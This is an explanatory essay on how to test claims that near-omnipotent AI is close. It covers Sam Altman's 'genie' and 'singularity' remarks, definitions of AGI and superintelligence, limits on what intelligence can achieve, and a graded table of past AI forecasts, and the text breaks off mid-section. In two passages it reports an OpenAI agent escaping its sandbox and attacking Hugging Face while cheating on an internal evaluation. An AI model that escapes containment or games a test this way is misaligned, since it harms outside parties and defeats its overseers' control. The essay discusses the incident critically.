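# Promises of near-omnipotent AI assistants, and how to evaluate claims that transformative AI is close

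## What has been promised, and what do the words mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about how near it is and how anyone would know. The heads of the big AI companies have been vocal in that debate since late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and large numbers of people began to use such systems. They have said at various times that machines smarter than any human are some years away, one year away, or more or less here. A few of their statements go further and describe an assistant that could do practically anything its user asks.

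### The genie

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a statement of that sort in July 2026, in an interview on the podcast *Relentless*. *Un genio que concede cualquier deseo* (2026), from RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of Russia's state broadcaster, links to the recording at about minute 43 and quotes him as saying "Estamos cerca de crear un genio capaz de conceder cualquier deseo", or roughly, "We are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish." Demir (2026), in *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, dünyada "yapay zeka otoriterliği" oluşmasından korktuğunu söyledi*, gives the same sentence in Turkish for the Anadolu news agency. Altman was speaking English, so a translation back into English may differ slightly from his original words. But both translations contain the equivalents of "close" and "any", the two words the claim depends on.

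"Genie" is a figure of speech, but Altman went on as if the power were real. He wanted the first wishes to do broad good and to help many more people have many more wishes. He also described how odd it would be to make a wish, see the computer unexpectedly grant it, and then wonder what comes next. In the same interview, by Demir's account, he said one of his biggest fears was an "AI authoritarianism" in which some small group or company thinks it can control the world. His remedy was to make the technology extremely cheap, extremely powerful and available to everyone. His concern about who gets the wishes suggests that he expected more than a slightly better search engine.

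### First "in" the singularity, then "on the eve of" it

Most of the press focused on Altman's remark about the singularity rather than the one about the genie. PULSE's *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity* (2026), an automated tally of news coverage, lists 25 articles from 20 outlets. Seventeen of the headlines contain the word "singularity" and two mention a genie. In the episode, which came out on Saturday 25 July, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He added that he had waited for this his whole life and that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to Zahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*.

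The singularity is a supposed point after which AI-driven progress is too fast to predict or control. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Kurzweil had an unmistakable break in mind, but Altman argued in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the change would come gradually, with each new ability soon feeling routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation starts while daily life still looks normal, anyone can treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. It's hard to see how ordinary AI news could count against Altman's version.

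Days before the remark, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment), reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. This one was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Developers often build such evaluations as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare systems. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, replied to a post about the incident and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity".

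Brian Jackson, principal research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He told Fortune that an escape from the sandbox and a loss of control would be part of a singularity, but the other part would be AI "setting its own goals and intents" and sustaining itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models had crossed a boundary while working on a task that humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

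Jackson's reply is useful because it names things that somebody could look for. But it doesn't settle the matter against Altman, because progress could become too fast to predict while humans still set every goal. Jackson's test would then come out negative during a singularity. Jackson seems to have been talking about a runaway machine, and Altman about a runaway pace of improvement. Other commentators were also divided, as Mullick (2026) noted at the time in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims, titled his reply "Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity", while the Jerusalem Post found an expert at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, who thought Altman might be right.

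On 6 December 2026, the podcast *a16z* released another interview with Altman, in which he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The fullest account, Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), reports that he expected AI models to make discoveries that people had thought impossible, such as nanobots, a space elevator and an end to the common cold. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) said those inventions would come "soon". Altman also sounded warier than in July. He said governments would need to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can still understand it and predict what comes next, and he admitted that this was a hard conclusion for someone of his temperament.

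Taken literally, the singularity was already happening in July but still in the future in December. Nothing suggests Altman thought AI had gone backwards in between. In early November he told an audience in Abu Dhabi that, within the year, AI had gone from falling short of the smartest scientists to being smarter than most scientists, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu*.

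The two remarks can both be true if "singularity" has two senses. Zahn explained the July singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, and someone could argue that this had partly begun by the summer. In December, Altman described the moment when "we push the button on full RSI" as a choice that still lay ahead, and he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself more capable without human input and the improved AI then does the same. If the singularity begins only with full RSI, the December remark was right and the July remark was premature.

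That charitable reading might be correct, but a listener in July could not have arrived at it. Or perhaps people just talk loosely on podcasts. Either way, the word gave listeners no definite information. If someone said in July that a pot of water was boiling, and in December that it was about to boil, a bystander could use a thermometer to find out which remark was wrong. But Sanders observes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, so nobody can show whether Altman was right or wrong on either occasion.

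### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

The other big terms are somewhat better defined. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at most or all mental work, but definitions differ. Fortune (2025) described it as AI able to understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human can. Suppose a system drafts contracts, writes software and does the accounts as well as a professional, but can't reliably read a wiring diagram. It arguably qualifies as AGI if the standard is "most" mental work, but not if the standard is "any" intellectual task. Two people could therefore agree about what this system can do and still sincerely disagree about whether AGI exists.

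Claims about AGI can leave a lot of room for interpretation. Sam Altman told Forbes for a profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He added that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, though probably no big one. Both remarks appear in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a repost of a news item about the profile.

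Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at nearly all mental work. Quartz described it as an AI "cleverer than all humans", which could mean cleverer than any individual person or cleverer than everybody put together. A system that is better than the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law would meet the first, weaker standard, but it might still be less capable than the world's chemists working together over a decade.

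The US government has since made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Readers therefore can't tell how capable a system is from the phrase's use in a US government document, since it presumably covers even an ordinary spam filter.

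Transformative AI differs from both because it is defined by its effects, whatever the system's abilities. AGI could exist in a laboratory for years and transform nothing because it cost too much to run or nobody trusted it. And a collection of narrower tools, none of them close to AGI, could in principle remake the economy. Statisticians already measure economies, which should help anyone who wants to check a claim. But Altman said in December that AI is "massively deflationary", so GDP might fall while people's effective quality of life rises a lot. He may be right that much of the gain would not show up in GDP. But GDP is the measure most people would check first, so a forecaster who expects a transformation that could lower it needs to say which other number should rise.

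### Promises from other companies

Many others have made promises like Altman's. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have one, much like a personal genie, to help them reach their goals and become who they aspire to be. By then he had hired Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead the new Meta laboratory that would build it.

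Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. He distinguished the two senses of superintelligence and gave each a date, the first of which has passed.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks at a time. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

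### Reports, forecasts and visions

It is more useful to sort such statements by how a listener could check them than by how bold they sound. Some are reports about an existing system, which somebody with access could examine today. Others are dated forecasts, which can be proved wrong when the date arrives. The rest are visions, which describe a future without saying when it will come.

In January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, Altman wrote on X: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." The first half is a forecast that expired at the end of February, and the second half is a report of what existed at the time. He also told OpenAI's fans to cut their expectations by "100x". Altman sometimes plays down his company's progress, even though a chief executive may gain from bold claims, and a reader who assumes he always talks it up will misread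 those statements.

The Abu Dhabi remark about scientists is also a report, and a bold one. It can be checked now, once there is a test of "smarter". In a different interview, Altman forecast that robots would reach the mass market, as ChatGPT had, within two to three years, or by about 2029. 龙 summarised that interview for a Chinese financial news site in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman also called AGI "very near" in the interview and placed GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, close to the threshold, but he gave no date.

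Some statements sound more testable than they are. In a September 2024 essay quoted by Windows Central, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" and that "it may take longer". Counting in days sounds precise, but two thousand days from then ends in early 2030 and five thousand in the middle of 2038, and "it may take longer" removes even that limit. Amodei's "as early as 2026" gives only the earliest plausible date, so the end of that year can't prove it wrong. "We are in the singularity" is phrased as a report, but without a measure to go with it, it is as uncheckable as any vision.

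Promises about timing usually rely on words like "close", which suggest that something will happen soon but set no deadline by which critics could judge the promise broken. Altman has said humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence", a phrase Quartz reported. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that in October 2026 Altman proposed having OpenAI's robots work on self-replicating data centres, which he described as "within grasp". Zuckerberg said superintelligence was "in sight".

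The visions may still be true and sincere without a date. Engineers can often see where their work is heading well before they can say when it will get there, and a made-up date would be worse than none. When the hosts of *a16z* brought up the years ahead, Altman reasonably said that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. Sanders adds that many researchers doubt that a fast takeoff is near, citing limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. They could be wrong too, and dismissing the genie merely because Altman gave no date would be the same mistake as believing in it because he sounded sure. But nobody can judge whether his statement was right until someone supplies a date and says which wishes would count.

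## What would a system have to do to grant any wish?

Altman didn't list the wishes he had in mind, so anyone testing his statement has to supply them. A good first step is to sort wishes by what fulfilling them would take, because a smarter machine would help enormously with some and hardly at all with others.

### Six kinds of wish

Some wishes are only for information. A tenant wants to know whether her landlord can evict her in March, and the answer is in statutes, court rulings and her lease. More intelligence helps a lot here, unless the answer depends on a fact that nobody recorded.

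Other wishes require work on a computer, such as building a booking system for a small clinic. Intelligence is again most of what the AI needs, but it also needs access to the clinic's accounts and has to get through hundreds of steps without a serious mistake. It needs to know how the receptionists really handle a double booking, which probably nobody has written down.

Mending a leaking roof takes physical action. An AI without a body, however clever, can diagnose the leak and hire a roofer, but it needs a robot to do the repair itself. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. The space elevator he mentioned in December would also take physical work, on a vast scale. It needs a cable tens of thousands of kilometres long, made of a material that nobody can yet produce at anything near that length.

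Finding a cure for the common cold, another of the December examples that Sanders reported, requires experiments. A more intelligent system can pick better candidate drugs and waste fewer trials on bad ones, but it can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner, and human trials often take years. Altman may have become more cautious about this. In August, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), a diary column in The New World, described him as having made a U-turn on how soon AI would bring health breakthroughs.

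Some wishes depend on other people's consent. A man may wish that his neighbour would sell him her garden. An AI can write him a better offer, but she may still refuse because she loves the garden.

Physics or logic forbids the remaining wishes. Nobody can visit another star and return within a week, and nobody can name the largest prime number, because there isn't one. A more intelligent system could only explain more clearly why these wishes are impossible. Ordinary wishes can also become impossible when more than one person has such a system. If two candidates both wish to win the same election, one of them will lose, however capable their systems are. Altman wants the technology to be available to everyone, but then it couldn't grant every wish, because some people's wishes would conflict.

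So the statement is false if taken completely literally, but that doesn't refute what Altman meant. The interesting wishes are possible but hard to grant.

### What more intelligence can't buy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies an idea from economics to such wishes. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, extra pilots don't help much. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

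Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve. First, the outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails. Even an incredibly powerful AI could generally forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only a little further ahead than today's computers can. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei names nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that regulation or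 misplaced fear held back. Fifth, physical laws are absolute.

Chaos and missing data can prevent a system from granting even wishes that look easy. No forecaster can reliably tell you whether it will rain on your wedding day in eighteen months, and very probably no AI could either, even though the answer is a single word and giving it requires no robot, laboratory or permission.

Amodei nevertheless expects a great deal from AI in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks having many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. One of his reasons is that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part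 of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

These are reasonable arguments, but the tenfold figure is a guess, and Amodei warns that the whole essay consists of guesses. The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one unexplained oddity among many, and a million virtual biologists would have had to investigate many of the others too, while competing for the same laboratory equipment.

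### Why a capable machine might change little for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the delay comes after a capable AI system exists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use the products, and society slowly reorganizes around them. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more), an AI code editor, and individuals who use AI to make simple apps.

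Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

In a more recent example from medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly copying the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Errors like that are hard to find in advance, so hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

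In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can't remove many of these obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside the AI. For example, software can't shorten a hospital's approval process by rewriting itself. In their original essay, they also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which matters for the man who wants the garden.

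AI's slow spread through institutions is a serious objection to claims that it will soon transform the economy. It is a much weaker objection to claims that a system could grant any wish, because such a system has to satisfy only one person at a time. A clinic that wishes for a booking system can have it next week even if the rest of the health service takes until 2050 to reorganise. The slow spread delays only the wishes that depend on slow institutions.

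The precedent is also imperfect because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that housed them, while a sufficiently capable AI might do much of that work. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, raises the possibility that an AI that becomes superhuman at coding will have learned general skills that transfer to other fields without much real-world feedback. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a transformation can start gradually and still be unlike any earlier one.

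Some of the essay's evidence is also dated. It reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That was a fair point at the time, but the figures are more than two years old and are weak evidence of how people work now.

### Do robots, parallel experiments and simulation remove the limits?

Optimists reply that intelligence can be used to loosen the constraints on it. Amodei himself suggests that AI might invent laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or make clinical trials cheaper and less bureaucratic. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first, with AI overcoming more of the obstacles over time. Altman goes further and says that with abundant intelligence and energy, "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". This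 assumes good governance and skips from theory to practice, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

Robots would help with the roof and in the laboratory, where they could run experiments all night. But somebody has to build the robots first, along with the factories, mines and power stations needed to make and run them. AI could speed that up too, though a factory still takes time to build.

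Parallel experiments help a lot when scientists have many separate ideas to test, but much less when a single experiment takes a long time. If it takes five years to show whether a drug is safe, running a hundred trials at once will produce more results, but they will still take five years.

Simulation could in principle get rid of the wait. For example, AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars also learned through repeated practice and improvement, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads hurt people. A programmer can write down the exact rules of chess but not those of a human liver, and making a simulated liver good enough to trust would take many experiments on real ones.

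The optimists' case is weakest on speed. They can name a way round almost every limit, but Amodei concedes that the key question is how fast it all happens and in what order, and neither he nor Altman has a well-supported answer. Sceptics, however, tend to treat every delay as unavoidable. Clinical trials take a long time partly because of biology, but also because of paperwork, which governments can change quickly when they want to.

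### Saying what you want

A system that could do all of this would still have to do what the user really wanted. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed this problem in his 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He recalled the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. Part of his concern was speed. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

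Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated the worry in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, which meets your request because it moves her further from the centre.

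If the wish rules out explosions, she could still fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. Each added condition leaves other ways for the wish to go wrong, because "get her out" stands for many things the user values, including her life, her health, her peace of mind and, to a lesser degree, the dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the genie shares all the standards by which the user would judge the result. He makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A weak genie can repeatedly misunderstand people without doing much harm. But a system that can grant nearly any wish is powerful by definition, so the exception can't apply to Altman's genie.

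Today's language models fill in most of the unstated conditions in a request. A chatbot asked to get someone's mother out of a fire won't suggest blowing up the house, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people rescue their mothers and want them alive afterwards. Users can therefore ask for things in a sentence or two and usually get something sensible, which is a good reply to the story of the literal-minded genie.

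It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point, however. In a note he added in 2024, he says he never meant that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. His claim was about how much has to go into the system's goals. A con man may understand his victim's wishes perfectly and have no intention of fulfilling them. Zahn reported that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to complete a test. The models could probably have worked out that their developers wouldn't approve. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that a system which understands instructions well can still overstep them.

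A more ordinary problem is that users often haven't decided what they want. Someone who wishes for "a nice house near work" may not know how he would trade a garden against a shorter commute until he has seen a few houses. Even a system that could read his mind couldn't find a preference he hasn't formed yet. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into specifying it, and they expect specification to become a larger part of human work. A system that grants wishes well would therefore have to ask questions, and some wishes would take a long conversation.

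The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that helps show how much control a wish gives a system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues an open-ended goal in the world without waiting for orders. The tenant with the eviction question needs only an oracle, and the clinic needs a genie. But "keep my mother healthy" has no end point, so a system granting that wish would have to keep watching and acting for years, perhaps against the wishes of her doctors or the mother herself. The broader and longer-lasting the wish, the more a genie granting it resembles a sovereign, and Bostrom thought the difference between the two was smaller than it first appears.

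### "Any" is about the worst case

An AI that granted 95 wishes out of 100 would be astonishing, but a promise to grant "any wish" is false if there is even one possible wish the AI can't grant. People do use "any" loosely to mean "almost any", as when they say that any taxi driver knows the way to the station. The difference still matters to a user, who has one particular wish and no way of knowing whether it is among the 95.

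Long tasks widen the gap. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it rises to about 90%. So an improvement that a user would hardly notice on a single step can turn a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. For a task with 1,000 steps, the 99.9% system's chance of success also falls to about 37%.

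That calculation is often too pessimistic, because competent workers check what they do. Suppose the AI gets 99% of steps right, catches nine out of ten of its errors, and retries each step where it caught one. Errors then remain in about 0.11% of steps, 0.1% because the check missed them and about 0.01% because the second try also failed. Over 100 steps, this raises the chance of success from 37% to about 90%, nearly as much as if the AI made a tenth as many errors in the first place.

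To correct an error, though, the AI must be able to notice it and undo it. Both are easier in software, where programmers can run tests and restore yesterday's version, than in surgery or after an email has gone to the wrong person. Checking also won't help much if the AI misunderstood the wish at the start, because it can then carry out every step correctly and still deliver the wrong thing.

Errors may not be independent, either. In an extreme case, the AI would fail at every step of 1% of tasks and never fail on the others. It would still get 99% of all steps right, but it would complete 99% of tasks instead of 37%. Wishes in the remaining 1% would fail on every attempt, so the claim that the AI can grant any wish would still be false.

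### Seven blanks to fill in

A claim like Altman's becomes testable once somebody specifies the deadline, the system, the tasks it will complete, the success rate, the cost, the most human help allowed, and who will judge the result. If any of these is missing, one side can avoid admitting it was wrong. For example, a company could spend a million dollars on the clinic's booking system and claim to have granted the wish if there were no limit on cost. Its engineers could also quietly fix the result if there were no limit on human help.

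Sherwood News quotes Altman asking whether AGI has to match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it must be. He admitted that he had no precise answers yet, but said that if you could hire an AI as a remote employee who was a great software engineer, many people would call that "AGI-ish". His example is a useful basis for a middle reading of the genie statement, between a weak reading that requires little more than a good assistant and a strong one in which "any" is literal.

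| | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One AI product on public sale | One AI product on public sale | One AI product on public sale, plus any robots and laboratories it can hire |
| Tasks | Information and computer work that takes a skilled person up to a day | Whatever a skilled remote employee could get done in a month, including ordering goods and hiring tradespeople | Anything that physics and logic allow and that overrides nobody's consent, including construction and experiments |
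| Success rate | 80% on average | 95% on average, and at least 90% in every occupation | 300 wishes out of 300 |
| Cost | No more than the skilled person would charge | No more than the employee's pay | No more than the cheapest existing way to get the same result, if there is one |
| Human help | The user answers questions | The user answers questions, and tradespeople do physical work on the AI's instructions | The user states the wish, answers questions and approves the plan |
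| Date | 31 July 2028 | 31 July 2028 | 31 July 2031 |
| Judge | Professionals who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work | A testing body that no AI company pays | The same body, drawing wishes at random from a pool that sceptics wrote |

The numbers are judgement calls, and a reader can change one and keep the rest. Two years seems a generous definition of "close" when a company is talking about its own product. The strong reading allows five years because the AI has to finish its buildings and experiments by then, and even that may be unfairly short for some of them. No finite test can prove that a system grants any wish, but a perfect score on 300 random wishes would be good evidence that its true success rate is above 99%, since a system with a 99% rate would get through them all without a failure only about 5% of the time.

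Altman almost certainly meant more than the weak reading. RT en Español reports that he called the range of possibilities (in translation) "incredibly broad and creative", and nobody would describe a day's office work that way. His later talk of nanobots and a space elevator points towards the strong reading. But he was speaking off the cuff on a podcast, and the middle reading is probably the fairest standard to hold him to, because it's close to one he has suggested. An AI that couldn't cure a cold could still meet that standard, and it would be extraordinary.

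## How have earlier promises about AI turned out?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". His promise was about as sweeping as Altman's, but it had a deadline, and by 1985 it had clearly failed.

### From Simon to Siri

Simon had also been too bold in 1957, when he and his colleague Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

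The governments funding the research lost patience. In the US, an official review in 1966 led to deep cuts in funding for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government cut most of its support. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It fell again later in the decade, when companies found that the programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Researchers call these funding collapses "AI winters".

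Later disappointments look more like Altman's genie, because companies were selling an assistant. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then applied it to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in 2013 that Watson would help in its mission to end cancer, but it spent about $62 million on the project and shelved it before doctors used the system in routine care. Quiz questions have known, written answers, but a cancer patient's notes are often incomplete, and the right treatment may be unknown.

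Apple launched Siri in 2011 as an assistant that "helps you get things done just by asking". People mostly asked it and its rivals to set timers, play music and report the weather. In 2023, while promoting a new chatbot, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the *Financial Times* that these voice assistants, including Microsoft's own, had all been "dumb as a rock".

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Old and new predictions both showed this pattern, so the expected date kept moving later. Perhaps forecasters favor dates about twenty years away because they are near enough to interest an audience but far enough off that the forecaster may have retired by then.

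Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a half-serious claim that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it before they die. If so, older forecasters should predict a shorter wait. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern.

They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and this finding became well known. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed.

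That same year Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* that the early hype was real but came largely from a few outspoken people. Many of their colleagues were more cautious or made no public forecasts. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems. So the old joke that AI has always been twenty years away is unfair to most of the field. Similarly, a few famous chief executives may be a poor guide to what researchers think now.

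### Ten dated claims since 2016

Several people now check how AI forecasts turned out. Jessica Taylor grades a batch every year, most recently in *2025 in AI predictions*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) checks well-known claims against dated evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups, along with his own, with 18 months of progress.

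The ten claims below are all fairly prominent, so they aren't a random sample of what people expected.

| Who and when | Exact words | Deadline | Outcome | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed | Whether to count jobs or accuracy at reading scans |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Which abilities count, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others |
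| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed outside software | How much "may" promises, and whether coding agents are enough |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for code in general | Whose code, and how to count it |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open | How to show that a system matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
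| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of ten hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right | Little, though AI could perhaps do one of them, a test of reading comprehension |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, July 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | July 2026 | Right, or about two months late | Whether solving famous problems makes a system a mathematician |
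| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026" | Mid-2026 | Probably right, if succeeding half the time is enough | The success rate |
| Elon Musk, 2025, on superintelligence | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open until 31 December, but a miss looks very likely | Little, because Musk defined it as "smarter than any human at anything" |
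| OpenAI, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | What an intern has to be able to do |

Forecasts about what AI could do in mathematics and software were fairly accurate, but forecasts about people's jobs were inaccurate. Ten claims are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much of the delay comes after a capable system exists.

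Whether Hinton's forecast failed can depend on the test used. AI Forecast Ledger lists the claim as "Radiologists obsolete" and counts it as a failure if the workforce kept growing. The number of American radiologists did grow, by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But Hinton said that software would do better than radiologists, and that it might take ten years. A fair test would compare the two at reading scans. He also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which was clearly bad advice.

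He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) used this admission to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is limited evidence for such a general claim.

Altman also said that agents might "materially change the output of companies". Consumer agents that could book a trip or order a meal appeared in 2025 but struggled to get widespread use, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Coding agents did much better. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Altman was arguably right about software companies but early about hospitals and law firms.

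OpenAI set the goal of building an AI research intern, defined what would count as one, and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had succeeded. Altman had named a target month in advance and warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", which is more than most forecasters do. Outsiders can still dispute whether "intern" is the right word, since OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October.

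Schmidt's forecast is the most instructive of the ten. Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and anyone judging by track records would probably have agreed, because so many confident forecasts about AI had failed. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that a computer had checked the proof. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Within about a year, Marcus had turned out to be right about the ten tasks but wrong about mathematics.

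### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) recounts how Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The six months ended in September 2025.

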